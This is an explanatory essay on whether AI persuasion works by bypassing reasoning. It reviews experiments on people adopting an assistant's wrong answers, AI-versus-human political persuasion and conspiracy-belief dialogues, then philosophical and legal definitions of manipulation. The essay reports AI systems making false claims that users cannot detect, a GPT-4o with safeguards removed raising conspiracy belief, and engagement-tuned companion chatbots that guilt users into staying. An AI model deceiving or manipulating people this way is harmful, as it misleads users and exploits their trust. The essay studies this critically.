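In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8 per cent right. Those with access to AI got 71.0 per cent right when the AI was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never consulted it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

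Access to AI also made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0 per cent, against 65.3 per cent for those without access, and it did not fall significantly as the AI gave more wrong answers. In Chaiken and Ledgerwood's theory, people stop thinking once they feel confident enough, so a ready answer could bring someone to that point without any persuasion.

The assistant in this experiment reduced the work people had to do. Nothing overloaded them or played on their emotions, and the assistant had no profile of them. If people stopped thinking, it was probably because the answer was easy to get and they trusted its source. A company might therefore be able to get people to accept its recommendations by giving plain answers through a trusted assistant, without the emotional, taxing content that steps 1 and 2 describe.

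Shaw and Nave tested whether time pressure makes this worse. In their second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had unlimited time. On puzzles without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. But people with the time limit did not consult the AI more often. They used it on 49.9 per cent of the puzzles where it was available, compared with 53.9 per cent for people with unlimited time. They also followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 against 74.6 per cent).

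Time pressure made people less able to correct the AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and looked at cases in which people had consulted the AI and received a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected this answer and found the right one in only 6.2 per cent of cases, about 12 points fewer than without time pressure. In another 13.8 per cent, they rejected the AI's answer but gave a wrong one of their own. Time pressure is not the same as cognitive load, but step 3 suggests that it should make people rely more on whatever shortcut is available. In these experiments, people already relied heavily on the AI, and time pressure mostly made those who tried to answer for themselves more likely to get it wrong.

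Some people resisted the AI's influence. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the AI once or never, and whether its answers were correct made no significant difference to their results. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking ("need for cognition") and people who scored higher on a short test of reasoning ability were less likely to adopt them. These are correlations, but they fit Petty and Cacioppo's model, in which scrutiny depends on both motivation and ability.

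### Is it really surrender?

Shaw and Nave infer from people's answers that they "surrendered", a word that suggests they gave up thinking. When people consulted the AI and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2 per cent of the time, and each of these cases counted as surrender. This measure does not distinguish someone who checked the AI's explanation and wrongly found it convincing from someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

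Many of these people would also have been wrong without help. The AI's wrong answers were ones people are drawn to anyway, and those who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. In the first experiment, wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles. If the AI had no effect on puzzles where people did not consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528), which is a large effect for one sentence of advice and an explanation. People followed the bad advice in four in five of the cases where they asked for it, but on this rough estimate it made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have got right in only about a quarter.

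Following the AI was also a reasonable policy. The researchers had made the assistant wrong about half the time, but people with it still did slightly better overall than people without it (about 51 per cent against 46, averaging the two kinds of puzzle). Participants did not know that it had been instructed to give wrong answers, and an ordinary chatbot would probably have been right much more often. Someone who has found a source reliable has a good reason to use it without checking every answer. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational.

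The increase in confidence is harder to defend, because people using AI were about 12 points more confident but only about 5 points more accurate. They had become worse judges of their own performance, which in real life could stop them from seeking a second opinion when they need one.

The puzzles are also quite unlike most persuasion because each has one right answer, nobody has much at stake, and few people are attached to a particular answer. Someone who copies the answer to a puzzle might still argue for an hour about immigration. The woman with insomnia falls somewhere in between. She may have no view about treatments, so she could adopt the chatbot's recommendation as readily as the puzzle-solvers adopted its answers, but she has more at stake than they did.

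### Failing to notice false claims

If people were scrutinising what AI tells them, we might expect them to notice when much of it is wrong. In the experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check persuaders' claims by searching the web. They also asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, as their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

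Making false claims did not seem to make a persuader less effective. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change, and inaccurate claims were just as strongly associated with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The total number of claims predicted the persuasiveness of each group of human or AI persuaders better than the number of accurate claims did.

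People who believe a false claim may still have thought about it, because thinking is often not enough to detect the error. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that a housing policy cut rents by 8 per cent in another city, when the true figure is 2 per cent. She can deliberate well, asking whether the two cities are alike, whether something else could have lowered rents and whether an 8 per cent cut would be worth the cost. But to find out that the figure is wrong, she needs outside knowledge or a second source.

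These results therefore measure how easily people can be misled more than how much they think. A weak argument differs from a false premise because a careful reader can often see for herself that a conclusion doesn't follow. The test that Petty, Wells and Brock proposed depends on flaws of that kind. A useful experiment would include both weak arguments and false premises, to test whether people who miss a chatbot's invented statistics still notice its bad reasoning.

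### Signs that people weigh evidence

The strongest evidence that people keep deliberating comes from believers in conspiracy theories, who are supposed to be immune to argument. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and their evidence for it, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory with most participants and discussed an unrelated subject with the rest. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average after the persuasive conversations, and had not recovered two months later.

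The model could respond to the evidence each person gave. If a man believed that the US government had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 and cited the way a certain building fell, the model would explain how that building fell. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 99.2 per cent of them true. Belief did not fall when the conspiracy a person described had really happened.

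This looks like people changing their minds for good reasons, but the selectivity could come from the model's arguments rather than people's judgement. A model with information that a conspiracy was real may argue against it weakly or not at all.

In follow-up work, Costello and colleagues looked for the part of the conversation that mattered. When they told the model to persuade people without using facts and evidence, most of the effect went away. Other researchers told some participants that their partner was a human expert, and the conversations reduced belief about as well as when people knew it was AI. So facts seem to do the work here, and the effect does not depend on a special deference to machines. (It also suggests that the reluctance to argue with AI that Tomaino describes matters less for beliefs people hold strongly.)

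Political persuasion shows a similar pattern. In experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, the number of claims was more strongly associated with attitude change than the number of words. If people had been overwhelmed by the amount of text, the number of words should have mattered at least as much. But neither finding proves that people weighed the facts, since a long list of claims can also work as a cue. Researchers could check by having the model give the believer in a planned attack accurate, detailed facts that are irrelevant to his reasons. If those facts worked nearly as well as relevant ones, he was probably not weighing them.

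In a follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues used the same method to test whether GPT-4o could also raise belief in a conspiracy theory among people who were unsure about it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. The model was much less effective at promoting conspiracies when instructed to use only accurate information.

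The two sets of results fit together if people respond to evidence but cannot check it. The same process then moves them towards the truth when the evidence is good and away from it when the evidence is invented. Instructing the model to be accurate can give them protection that their own careful thought often cannot.

### What is left after ten months

How long persuasion lasts is another clue to how it happened. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, a person who thinks through an argument connects it with other things they know and goes over the reasons several times. The new attitude then has many supports, some of which will probably survive if the person forgets others. Someone who agrees because the speaker seemed expert or likeable has only one support, and loses it when they forget the speaker or stop connecting the speaker with the issue. Persuasion that involved little thought should therefore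 fade faster.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to AI or human persuaders about UK policy. The 2,782 who replied rated their attitudes again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the average effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

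AI persuasion retained 14 per cent of its effect, compared with 5 per cent for human persuasion. If AI persuaded people more shallowly, its effect should have faded faster, but there was no sign of this. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers.

This is weaker evidence of deliberation than it may appear, because the remaining effects were small relative to their uncertainty. The confidence interval for human persuaders ran from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they might have kept anything from none to about a quarter of their original effect. AI might also have kept up to about a quarter of its effect. The data are compatible with AI's effects fading somewhat faster than humans' effects. The researchers also did not plan this follow-up in advance.

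The comparison is also only between AI and people. Both effects faded, as they would if AI and people had both persuaded participants in a shallow way. But they could also have faded because participants met opposing arguments over the following months, or because policy questions do not matter much to most people. The full effect of the conspiracy conversations was still present after two months, while the large political experiments of 2025 kept roughly 40 per cent of their effect after one month. Perhaps people thought harder about a theory they cared about, or perhaps they rarely hear a good case for a conspiracy theory once they stop looking for one, but hear both sides of a political issue all the time.

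AI had persuaded participants to donate to Save the Children, but the effect did not detectably last. About four and a half months later, participants received a new £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity. Neither AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on this decision. A persuader who wants only one payment would still have succeeded, because the original donations had already been made.

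### Restoring scrutiny

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to get people to check the AI's answers. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for those without the incentives and feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent), so they had not become suspicious of everything it said.

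So at least some people could think about the AI's answers, and did when they had a reason to. But they still adopted more than half of its wrong answers. Among people who used the AI at least twice, those with incentives and feedback got 84.8 per cent of the puzzles right when the AI was correct and 40.6 per cent when it was wrong. That 44-point gap is not much smaller than the 50-point gap among people without incentives and feedback.

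The experiment combined money with feedback, so it does not show which one helped. Either could have made people try harder, but the feedback also revealed that the assistant was often wrong, which gave people a good reason to check it even if they were not trying harder. If the money helped, people should already be careful about decisions that affect their own finances, whereas if the feedback helped, they may stay careless wherever mistakes take a long time to notice.

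Giving people more time is simpler. It restored the influence of strong arguments in the research on distraction, and Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) found that a forced delay increased deliberation on puzzles like the ones Shaw and Nave used, while time pressure reduced it. Neither experiment involved AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI about changing the ingredients of meals. Some had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. These obstacles reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. However, people disliked the obstacles, and those who enjoy thinking less benefited least, though they probably needed the most help.

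Slowing the chatbot itself may not restore scrutiny. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and pace of the AI's messages, it became 4.2 points less persuasive, but perhaps only because people had fewer reasons to change their minds. In that case, a rule that made chatbots brief would keep good arguments from people as well as bad ones.

Researchers have tested remedies with AI only on tasks in which it gave advice and answers could be judged by a known standard. The participants in the puzzle experiment found out within seconds that the AI had misled them, but most persuasion offers no such standard to check against. If the woman with insomnia sleeps a little better after a month of treatment, she will not know whether the treatment helped, whether a cheaper one would have worked as well, or whether her sleep would have improved anyway, so she may go back to the chatbot trusting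 it as much as before.

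## When influence counts as manipulation

Step 4 of the argument is that influence is manipulation if it works by getting people to decide automatically. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, which classify both everyday cases and AI cases differently. Under some definitions, the company behind the chatbot manipulated the woman with insomnia only if it had a certain aim, and under others only if she failed to see how it was influencing her.

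### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Suppose a doctor wants a reluctant patient to take a drug. If she explains what the drug does and why he needs it, she is using rational persuasion. If she makes a threat so serious that no reasonable person would resist it, she is coercing him. If she invents a story about a patient who refused the drug and died, she is deceiving him.

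The doctor could also nudge the patient, which means changing how a choice is presented without removing any options or adding penalties. For example, she could say that 90 per cent of patients who take the drug recover, rather than that 10 per cent do not. She could instead make it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King classed a case like this last one as manipulation, because the doctor pressures the patient but still leaves him a choice.

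These categories overlap. Many philosophers treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and some think certain nudges are manipulative too. Defenders of nudges point out that the doctor has to present the figures some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another either, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

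Most philosophers also avoid making wrongness part of the definition of manipulation. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a bomb before it explodes seems both manipulative and justified. On a common view, manipulation is wrong unless something cancels or outweighs the objection to it. So even if step 4 were true, a particular use of AI persuasion could be manipulative and still be the right thing to do.

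### Getting round a person's reason

Step 4 draws on the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes a viewer want a drink without involving her beliefs or values. Real subliminal messages seem to have little effect, but if they worked this way, few people would hesitate to call them manipulation.

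Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes the Bible to win over religious voters. He manipulates them, and this works only because they reason from what they hear to the conclusion that he shares their values.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a weaker version, in which influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition can cover the doctor's choice between two ways of giving the same figure. It is also the closest of the main definitions to step 4, since someone who decides automatically is presumably not reflecting much.

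Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that many influences are not meant to engage reflection, yet are not manipulative. The encyclopedia gives the example of dressing smartly for an interview. The interviewer learns very little from a suit about how someone will work, but calling the applicant manipulative would be odd. Sunstein could reply that an interview leaves plenty of room for reflection, so the suit does not make the interviewer's reflection insufficient. But then the definition depends on a separate theory of how much reflection each situation requires.

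Gorin raises the opposite problem, that some manipulation fully engages reason. In one example, a man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that she can easily check, so that she will believe the lie when he tells it. Then he has to leave the country and never tells it. Gorin thinks that if she later read his journal, she could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating her, even though she had good reason to believe everything he said.

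Some people will feel that the man was only preparing to manipulate his friend. However, a company could easily do something similar. Suppose it makes its chatbot give reliable health advice for weeks, purely because users who trust the chatbot buy more of what it later recommends. The advice influences users by giving them good reasons, but many people would still say the company was manipulating them.

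### Leading people astray

On a second kind of account, manipulation is a form of trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a manipulator as adjusting another person's "psychological levers" of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. According to Noggle, a person acts manipulatively when trying to move someone else's levers away from the settings the manipulator considers ideal.

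People can manipulate each other without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so his sulking has not changed what she believes. He is trying to make his preference count for more in her decision than he thinks it should.

Noggle's account also explains why an appeal to feeling can be innocent. Someone might describe starving children vividly so that a listener feels as sad as their suffering warrants. The listener may respond immediately and without much thought, but the speaker is trying to move him towards the ideal. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and does not consider it manipulative. Step 4, however, implies that both Hansel and this speaker are manipulators if their listeners respond automatically.

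Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards, so on his account sincere people cannot manipulate anyone. A racist who stirs up fears he shares is not acting manipulatively, though Noggle thinks what he does may be even worse. An advertiser who honestly believed that a car would make its owner young and attractive would not be manipulating customers either. Other philosophers ask whether the influence actually produces a faulty belief or feeling, whatever the influencer thinks. By that standard, someone who passes on a mistake in good faith may count as a manipulator.

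Open pressure is a problem for both versions. A teenager might nag his parents for a new phone until they buy it to get some peace. The parents have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to cover such cases by arguing that pressure works through weakness of will, in which people act against their better judgement. That fits some parents, but others may correctly judge that peace is worth the price of a phone.

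### Influence that people do not see

Other philosophers think manipulation is hidden. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. In a companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), they describe manipulation as covertly subverting another person's power to make decisions.

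Suppose a system has learned that a woman gives in to offers more easily late at night, and holds one back until then. She can see the offer, but she cannot easily find out why it came so late. This is clearly manipulation on the hidden-influence account. The account also explains why people often feel manipulated only after they learn how something influenced them.

But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk retells an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill about a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She sees what he is doing, but she feels terrible and cancels the trip. In another example, from Gorin, someone competing for a promotion drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse.

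Klenk also describes a marketing expert approaching her thirtieth birthday who keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. This case is less clearly manipulation, since the advertisements may simply have reminded her of a question she had not settled.

Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence account has an unacceptable consequence. On that account, a salesperson who tries to play on a car buyer's pride has not manipulated him if the buyer sees through the attempt, so whether manipulation took place depends on how alert the buyer was. Governments might then conclude that they should educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

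This objection is weaker than the examples. A liar whom nobody believes has not deceived anyone, but people still blame the liar for trying. Susser and colleagues can likewise say that the salesperson tried to manipulate the buyer and failed. The example of the father is harder for them to answer, because he succeeded without hiding anything.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this account, manipulating a person means trying to get them to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for it. The manipulator does not have to hide anything or want the person to make a mistake.

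To apply the definition, Klenk asks whether the influencer would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. The meditation app Headspace, for example, sends its users reminders. These are manipulative if the designers would have sent anything that got people to open the app more often, but not if they chose the reminders because they show people that they have a reason to pause. Klenk now prefers "indifference" to "carelessness", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the older term suggested lazy people and did not fit a trickster who plans every detail.

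This account works well for the case of Gorin's liar. He gave his friend sound arguments only because they would win her trust, and he would have used bad ones if they had worked better.

The main objection to Klenk's account is that it covers too much. A father who gets his toddler into the bath by turning it into a game is not trying to show her why people wash. The applicant in the suit may not care whether it tells the interviewer anything relevant. Klenk accepts that a great deal of parenting and selling is manipulative in this sense, and denies that manipulation is always objectionable. That position is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" much less useful as a criticism. Anyone who shows that a chatbot manipulates people in Klenk's sense still has to explain what is wrong with its doing so.

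### Systems that may have no intentions

Suppose a program tests many versions of an app's messages and keeps the ones that lead to the most purchases. It might keep a message that makes lonely users feel guilty, although nobody at the company chose to use guilt. If a salesperson had written the same message to guilt lonely customers into buying, most people would call it manipulation.

Noggle's 1996 account requires an intention to lead people astray, so a program's persuasion counts as manipulation only if the program, or someone using it, has that intention. Susser and colleagues also describe manipulation as intentional, although the intention could be the company's. Sunstein's definition concerns whether the influence engages reflection, so it could apply to a system with no mind. Klenk's definition requires an aim, but the aim need not be to mislead. It fits well when a company sets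 the program a sales target and never checks how the program meets it.

Some human behaviour gives reason to doubt that manipulation must be intentional. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. If Joan is manipulating her relatives, manipulation does not require a conscious plan. Some philosophers take a middle position on technology, accepting that it can manipulate people in a looser sense or influence them in a way that resembles manipulation.

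Klenk also wrote that most AI systems could not even comprehend causality, let alone what a reason is, so perhaps they could influence people only carelessly. That was a fair point about software that recommends videos, but today's chatbots can set out the reasons for and against a purchase and say which are stronger, whether or not this amounts to real understanding. A company can train a chatbot to give users the reasons relevant to their choice, or train it only to sell. This difference in training seems more important for deciding whether users are facing manipulation than whether the chatbot has a mind.

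### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same four examples. The first is a true but frightening health warning, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. The second is a charity appeal that shows one hungry child. The third is a persuader who gives many accurate facts, all supporting one side. The fourth is a chatbot whose developers tuned it only for engagement, so it says whatever keeps people talking.

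| Case | Sunstein: too little reflection | Noggle: leading astray | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Klenk: indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening health warning | Only if fear crowds out thought | Not if the sender thinks the fear fits the danger | No, because the aim and method are obvious | Only if the sender would have used any image that worked |
| Photograph of one child | To some extent, if it works mainly through sympathy | Not if the charity thinks the sympathy is deserved | Unclear | Only if the charity cared about nothing but the donations |
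| Accurate, one-sided facts | Only if there are too many to weigh | Yes, if the persuader leaves out facts it considers relevant | Yes, if people cannot easily tell that facts are missing | Yes, if the persuader would have used anything that worked |
| Chatbot tuned for engagement | Depends on what it says | Not unless someone meant to mislead users | Yes, if it covertly exploits a weakness | Yes |

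A smoker who sees the health department's picture of a diseased lung may put the packet down at once, without deliberating. On Noggle's and Klenk's accounts, her quick reaction does not settle whether anyone has manipulated her. Showing her the same picture, with the same effect, is manipulative in Noggle's sense if the department thinks the danger is slight and wants to scare people anyway, but not if it thinks smoking is as dangerous as the picture suggests.

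The charity's photograph shows that "hidden influence" is ambiguous. Donors can see the child and know that the charity wants money, but they may not know that one child tends to move people more than a figure about thousands. If influence is hidden whenever people do not understand how it affects them, then so is a great deal of ordinary communication, including much good teaching. If it is hidden only when people do not notice the attempt to influence them, the photograph is not manipulation.

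Susser and colleagues could add that manipulation must exploit a weakness, but critics and defenders of charity appeals that picture a single child disagree about whether sympathy for that child is a weakness. On Noggle's account, an appeal is clearly manipulative, whatever picture it uses, if the charity deliberately doesn't tell donors that most of their money goes on salaries and other overheads.

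One-sided facts are the hardest case for step 4, because people may think carefully about each one. Noggle counts it as manipulation to flood someone with irrelevant information so that they cannot concentrate on what is relevant. The political chatbots that made dozens of claims in a conversation mostly kept to the issue, so the more serious question is what they left out. The setting also matters, because everyone in a courtroom knows that a lawyer is giving one side and another lawyer will give the other, while a person who asks a chatbot for advice may reasonably expect it to mention both.

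On Klenk's account, a persuader could be manipulating people even with true, relevant and fairly balanced facts, if it chose them only because they persuade. A chatbot that is instructed to persuade, and uses facts because they persuade best, comes close to this. Many people would find it strange to call this manipulation, because the users have been given good reasons and may have thought about them carefully.

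The accounts disagree most about chatbots tuned for engagement. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by hinting that there is one more thing the user should hear, and an app could have learned to do this without anyone intending it. This is among the clearest cases of manipulation on Klenk's account, but it may not be manipulation at all on Noggle's 1996 account. On Sunstein's, it depends on whether the reply keeps users from reflecting. Noggle's verdict becomes hard to defend if the company's staff know that the chatbot makes people feel guilty for leaving, think the guilt is undeserved and decide to keep such replies, because they are then leading people astray on purpose.

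Disagreements like these have led some philosophers to give up on a definition. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, suggests that no definition may capture manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen instead looks at how closely an influence resembles clear cases of manipulation, whose features include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency and having effects that the person does not want. The late-night offer seems more manipulative than the cigarette warning, and it has more of these features. However, this approach gives no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

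### Can an automatic response be a response to reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges usually work by giving people reasons, even if people do not notice. For example, when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, the staff may take this as a recommendation, and it is often sensible to follow a recommendation from someone who probably knows more. Levy therefore rejects the usual assumption behind the view that automatic influence is manipulative, which is that a quick response to a cue is not a response to reasons.

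Levy interprets an experiment with lung specialists in the same way. Of the specialists who read only about a patient's symptoms, 54 per cent said they would order a scan. Of those who also read that another doctor had already ordered one, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers saw the difference as an irrational bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another qualified doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

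This argument also applies to cognitive load. Levy thinks it makes sense for tired or busy people to give others' judgement more weight, because their own is temporarily worse. The woman with insomnia may have been doing this when she followed the chatbot's recommendation at two in the morning.

Critics reply that some nudges do not give reasons. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann (2021) argues that certain nudges bypass reasoning altogether by using mental shortcuts. For example, people tend to think something is common if examples come easily to mind, but remembering burglaries easily does not show that burglary is common. A persuader could exploit this shortcut by repeatedly telling vivid stories about burglaries, without recommending anything. Grundmann nonetheless thinks people can gain justified beliefs, and even knowledge, from such a nudge.

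Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone is nudging them, but warns that a designer can use their good reasoning for the designer's own ends. This is a serious worry about chatbots because, if users sensibly treat a chatbot's suggestions as expert advice, a company can profit by having it recommend whatever pays the company best.

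Levy agrees that nudges can do harm by presenting people with bad reasons, much as lies do. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Levy also allows that even nudges designed to make people more receptive to evidence may sometimes threaten autonomy. Levy's argument therefore does not excuse manipulative chatbots, but it does show that a fast, effortless response is not enough to prove that a person wasn't reasoning.

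Automatic processing is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A patient who takes an honest and competent doctor's advice without a second thought has decided automatically, but nobody has manipulated her. People can also be manipulated while thinking carefully. The liar's friend thought carefully about the liar's arguments, and a voter can spend an hour weighing facts that a chatbot has selected to mislead her. Only Sunstein's account makes the amount of reflection central. Even on that account, a quick decision is weak evidence of manipulation, because a reader may not bother to reflect on a message that gives her plenty to think about.

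Defenders of step 4 could say instead that automatic influence is manipulation when the persuader means it to give people beliefs, desires or feelings that they have no good reason for, or does not care whether it does. This is much more plausible, but whether influence counts as manipulation now depends mostly on the added condition about the persuader, and experiments on users cannot show whether a company meets it. The relevant evidence would include the instructions the company gave its chatbot, the results it trained the chatbot to produce, and what its staff did when they learned how the chatbot was getting those results.

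### Manipulation in law and in developers' rules

Regulators and developers need definitions they can apply without waiting for philosophers to agree. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of AI-written output, both likely to shape, reinforce or change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Rationally persuasive output does this by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does it by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine the quality, integrity or independence of people's decisions.

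These definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, so they don't require proof that the system or its developer had an intention. They leave the case of one-sided facts unclear, because a selection of true and relevant facts can fit the first definition and still misrepresent the overall picture. A default could also exploit a heuristic harmlessly, so a lot depends on the final condition about people's decisions.

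El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. They also note that rational persuasion can have bad results. Someone could give a babysitter excellent reasons to cook a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

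The European Union has put a concept of manipulation into law. An early draft of its AI Act concentrated on subliminal techniques. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a comment published on an OECD website, criticised this focus because the evidence that such techniques work is weak. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is broader. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal techniques and also "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but prohibits an AI system that uses them only if three further conditions hold:

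- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- It does so in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It does not mention informed decisions. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

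The Act combines elements of several philosophical accounts. The word "purposefully" suggests an intention, but a distorting effect is enough even if nobody intended it. The European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, say that the prohibition can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training without its developer intending this. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so a manipulative technique does not have to be hidden. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as long as it is transparent and gives accurate information. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final say.

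The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation from the prohibition. According to the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider factors such as how severe, lasting and reversible it is. One of their examples is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The prohibition does not apply because the discomfort of giving up does not count as significant harm. The chatbot would still be manipulating its users on most philosophical accounts.

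The cigarette warning and the charity's photograph would almost certainly be lawful even if an AI system had produced them. A chatbot tuned for engagement might break the law if it led children into seriously harmful compulsive use, but probably not if it only kept adults talking for another minute. The woman with insomnia might have some claim to protection under Article 5(1)(b), because the guidelines accept that a temporary situation such as heavy debt can make someone vulnerable. But if the treatment is safe and she can cancel it in the morning, it would be hard to show significant harm.

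Developers have set themselves stricter standards in some respects. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, requires Claude to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's idea that feelings should fit the situation. It must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This resembles the hidden-influence account, except that the account defines manipulation as hidden influence, while the constitution treats hiddenness only as a reason for suspicion.

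OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version prohibited models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, and listed psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as ways of doing so. This addressed one-sided presentation of facts more directly than the EU's prohibition does. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

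Anthropic's constitution also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because we feel compelled to. This rules out tuning Claude for engagement alone. But the constitution does not bind a company that turns another developer's freely available model into a companion app and trains it to keep people talking. The law is the only constraint on such a company, and the EU's prohibition on manipulation does not apply unless the harm is significant.

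## Hidden aims, and whether disclosure helps

Regulators and developers can do something milder than prohibit manipulation, which is to require disclosure. The idea is that influence loses much of its force once people know about it. Whether it does depends partly on what users don't know:

- They may not know that they are talking to an AI.
- They may not know what the AI is trying to achieve, such as a sale.
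- They may not know that it is using personal data about them.
- They may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade them at all.

The woman with insomnia knows that she is writing to a chatbot and that it remembers her rent. She probably would not know if the company earned a commission on the treatment, and she may take the recommendation for neutral advice. She would learn nothing new from a label marking the message as AI-written.

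To measure what concealment adds, researchers have to compare the same influence with and without it:

effect of concealment = shift when people do not know − shift when they do

Most trials of hidden aims measure only how far people shift when they do not know about the AI's aim. These trials show how much an AI with a hidden aim can influence people, but not how much of that influence depends on hiding the aim.

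### Hidden aims in advice

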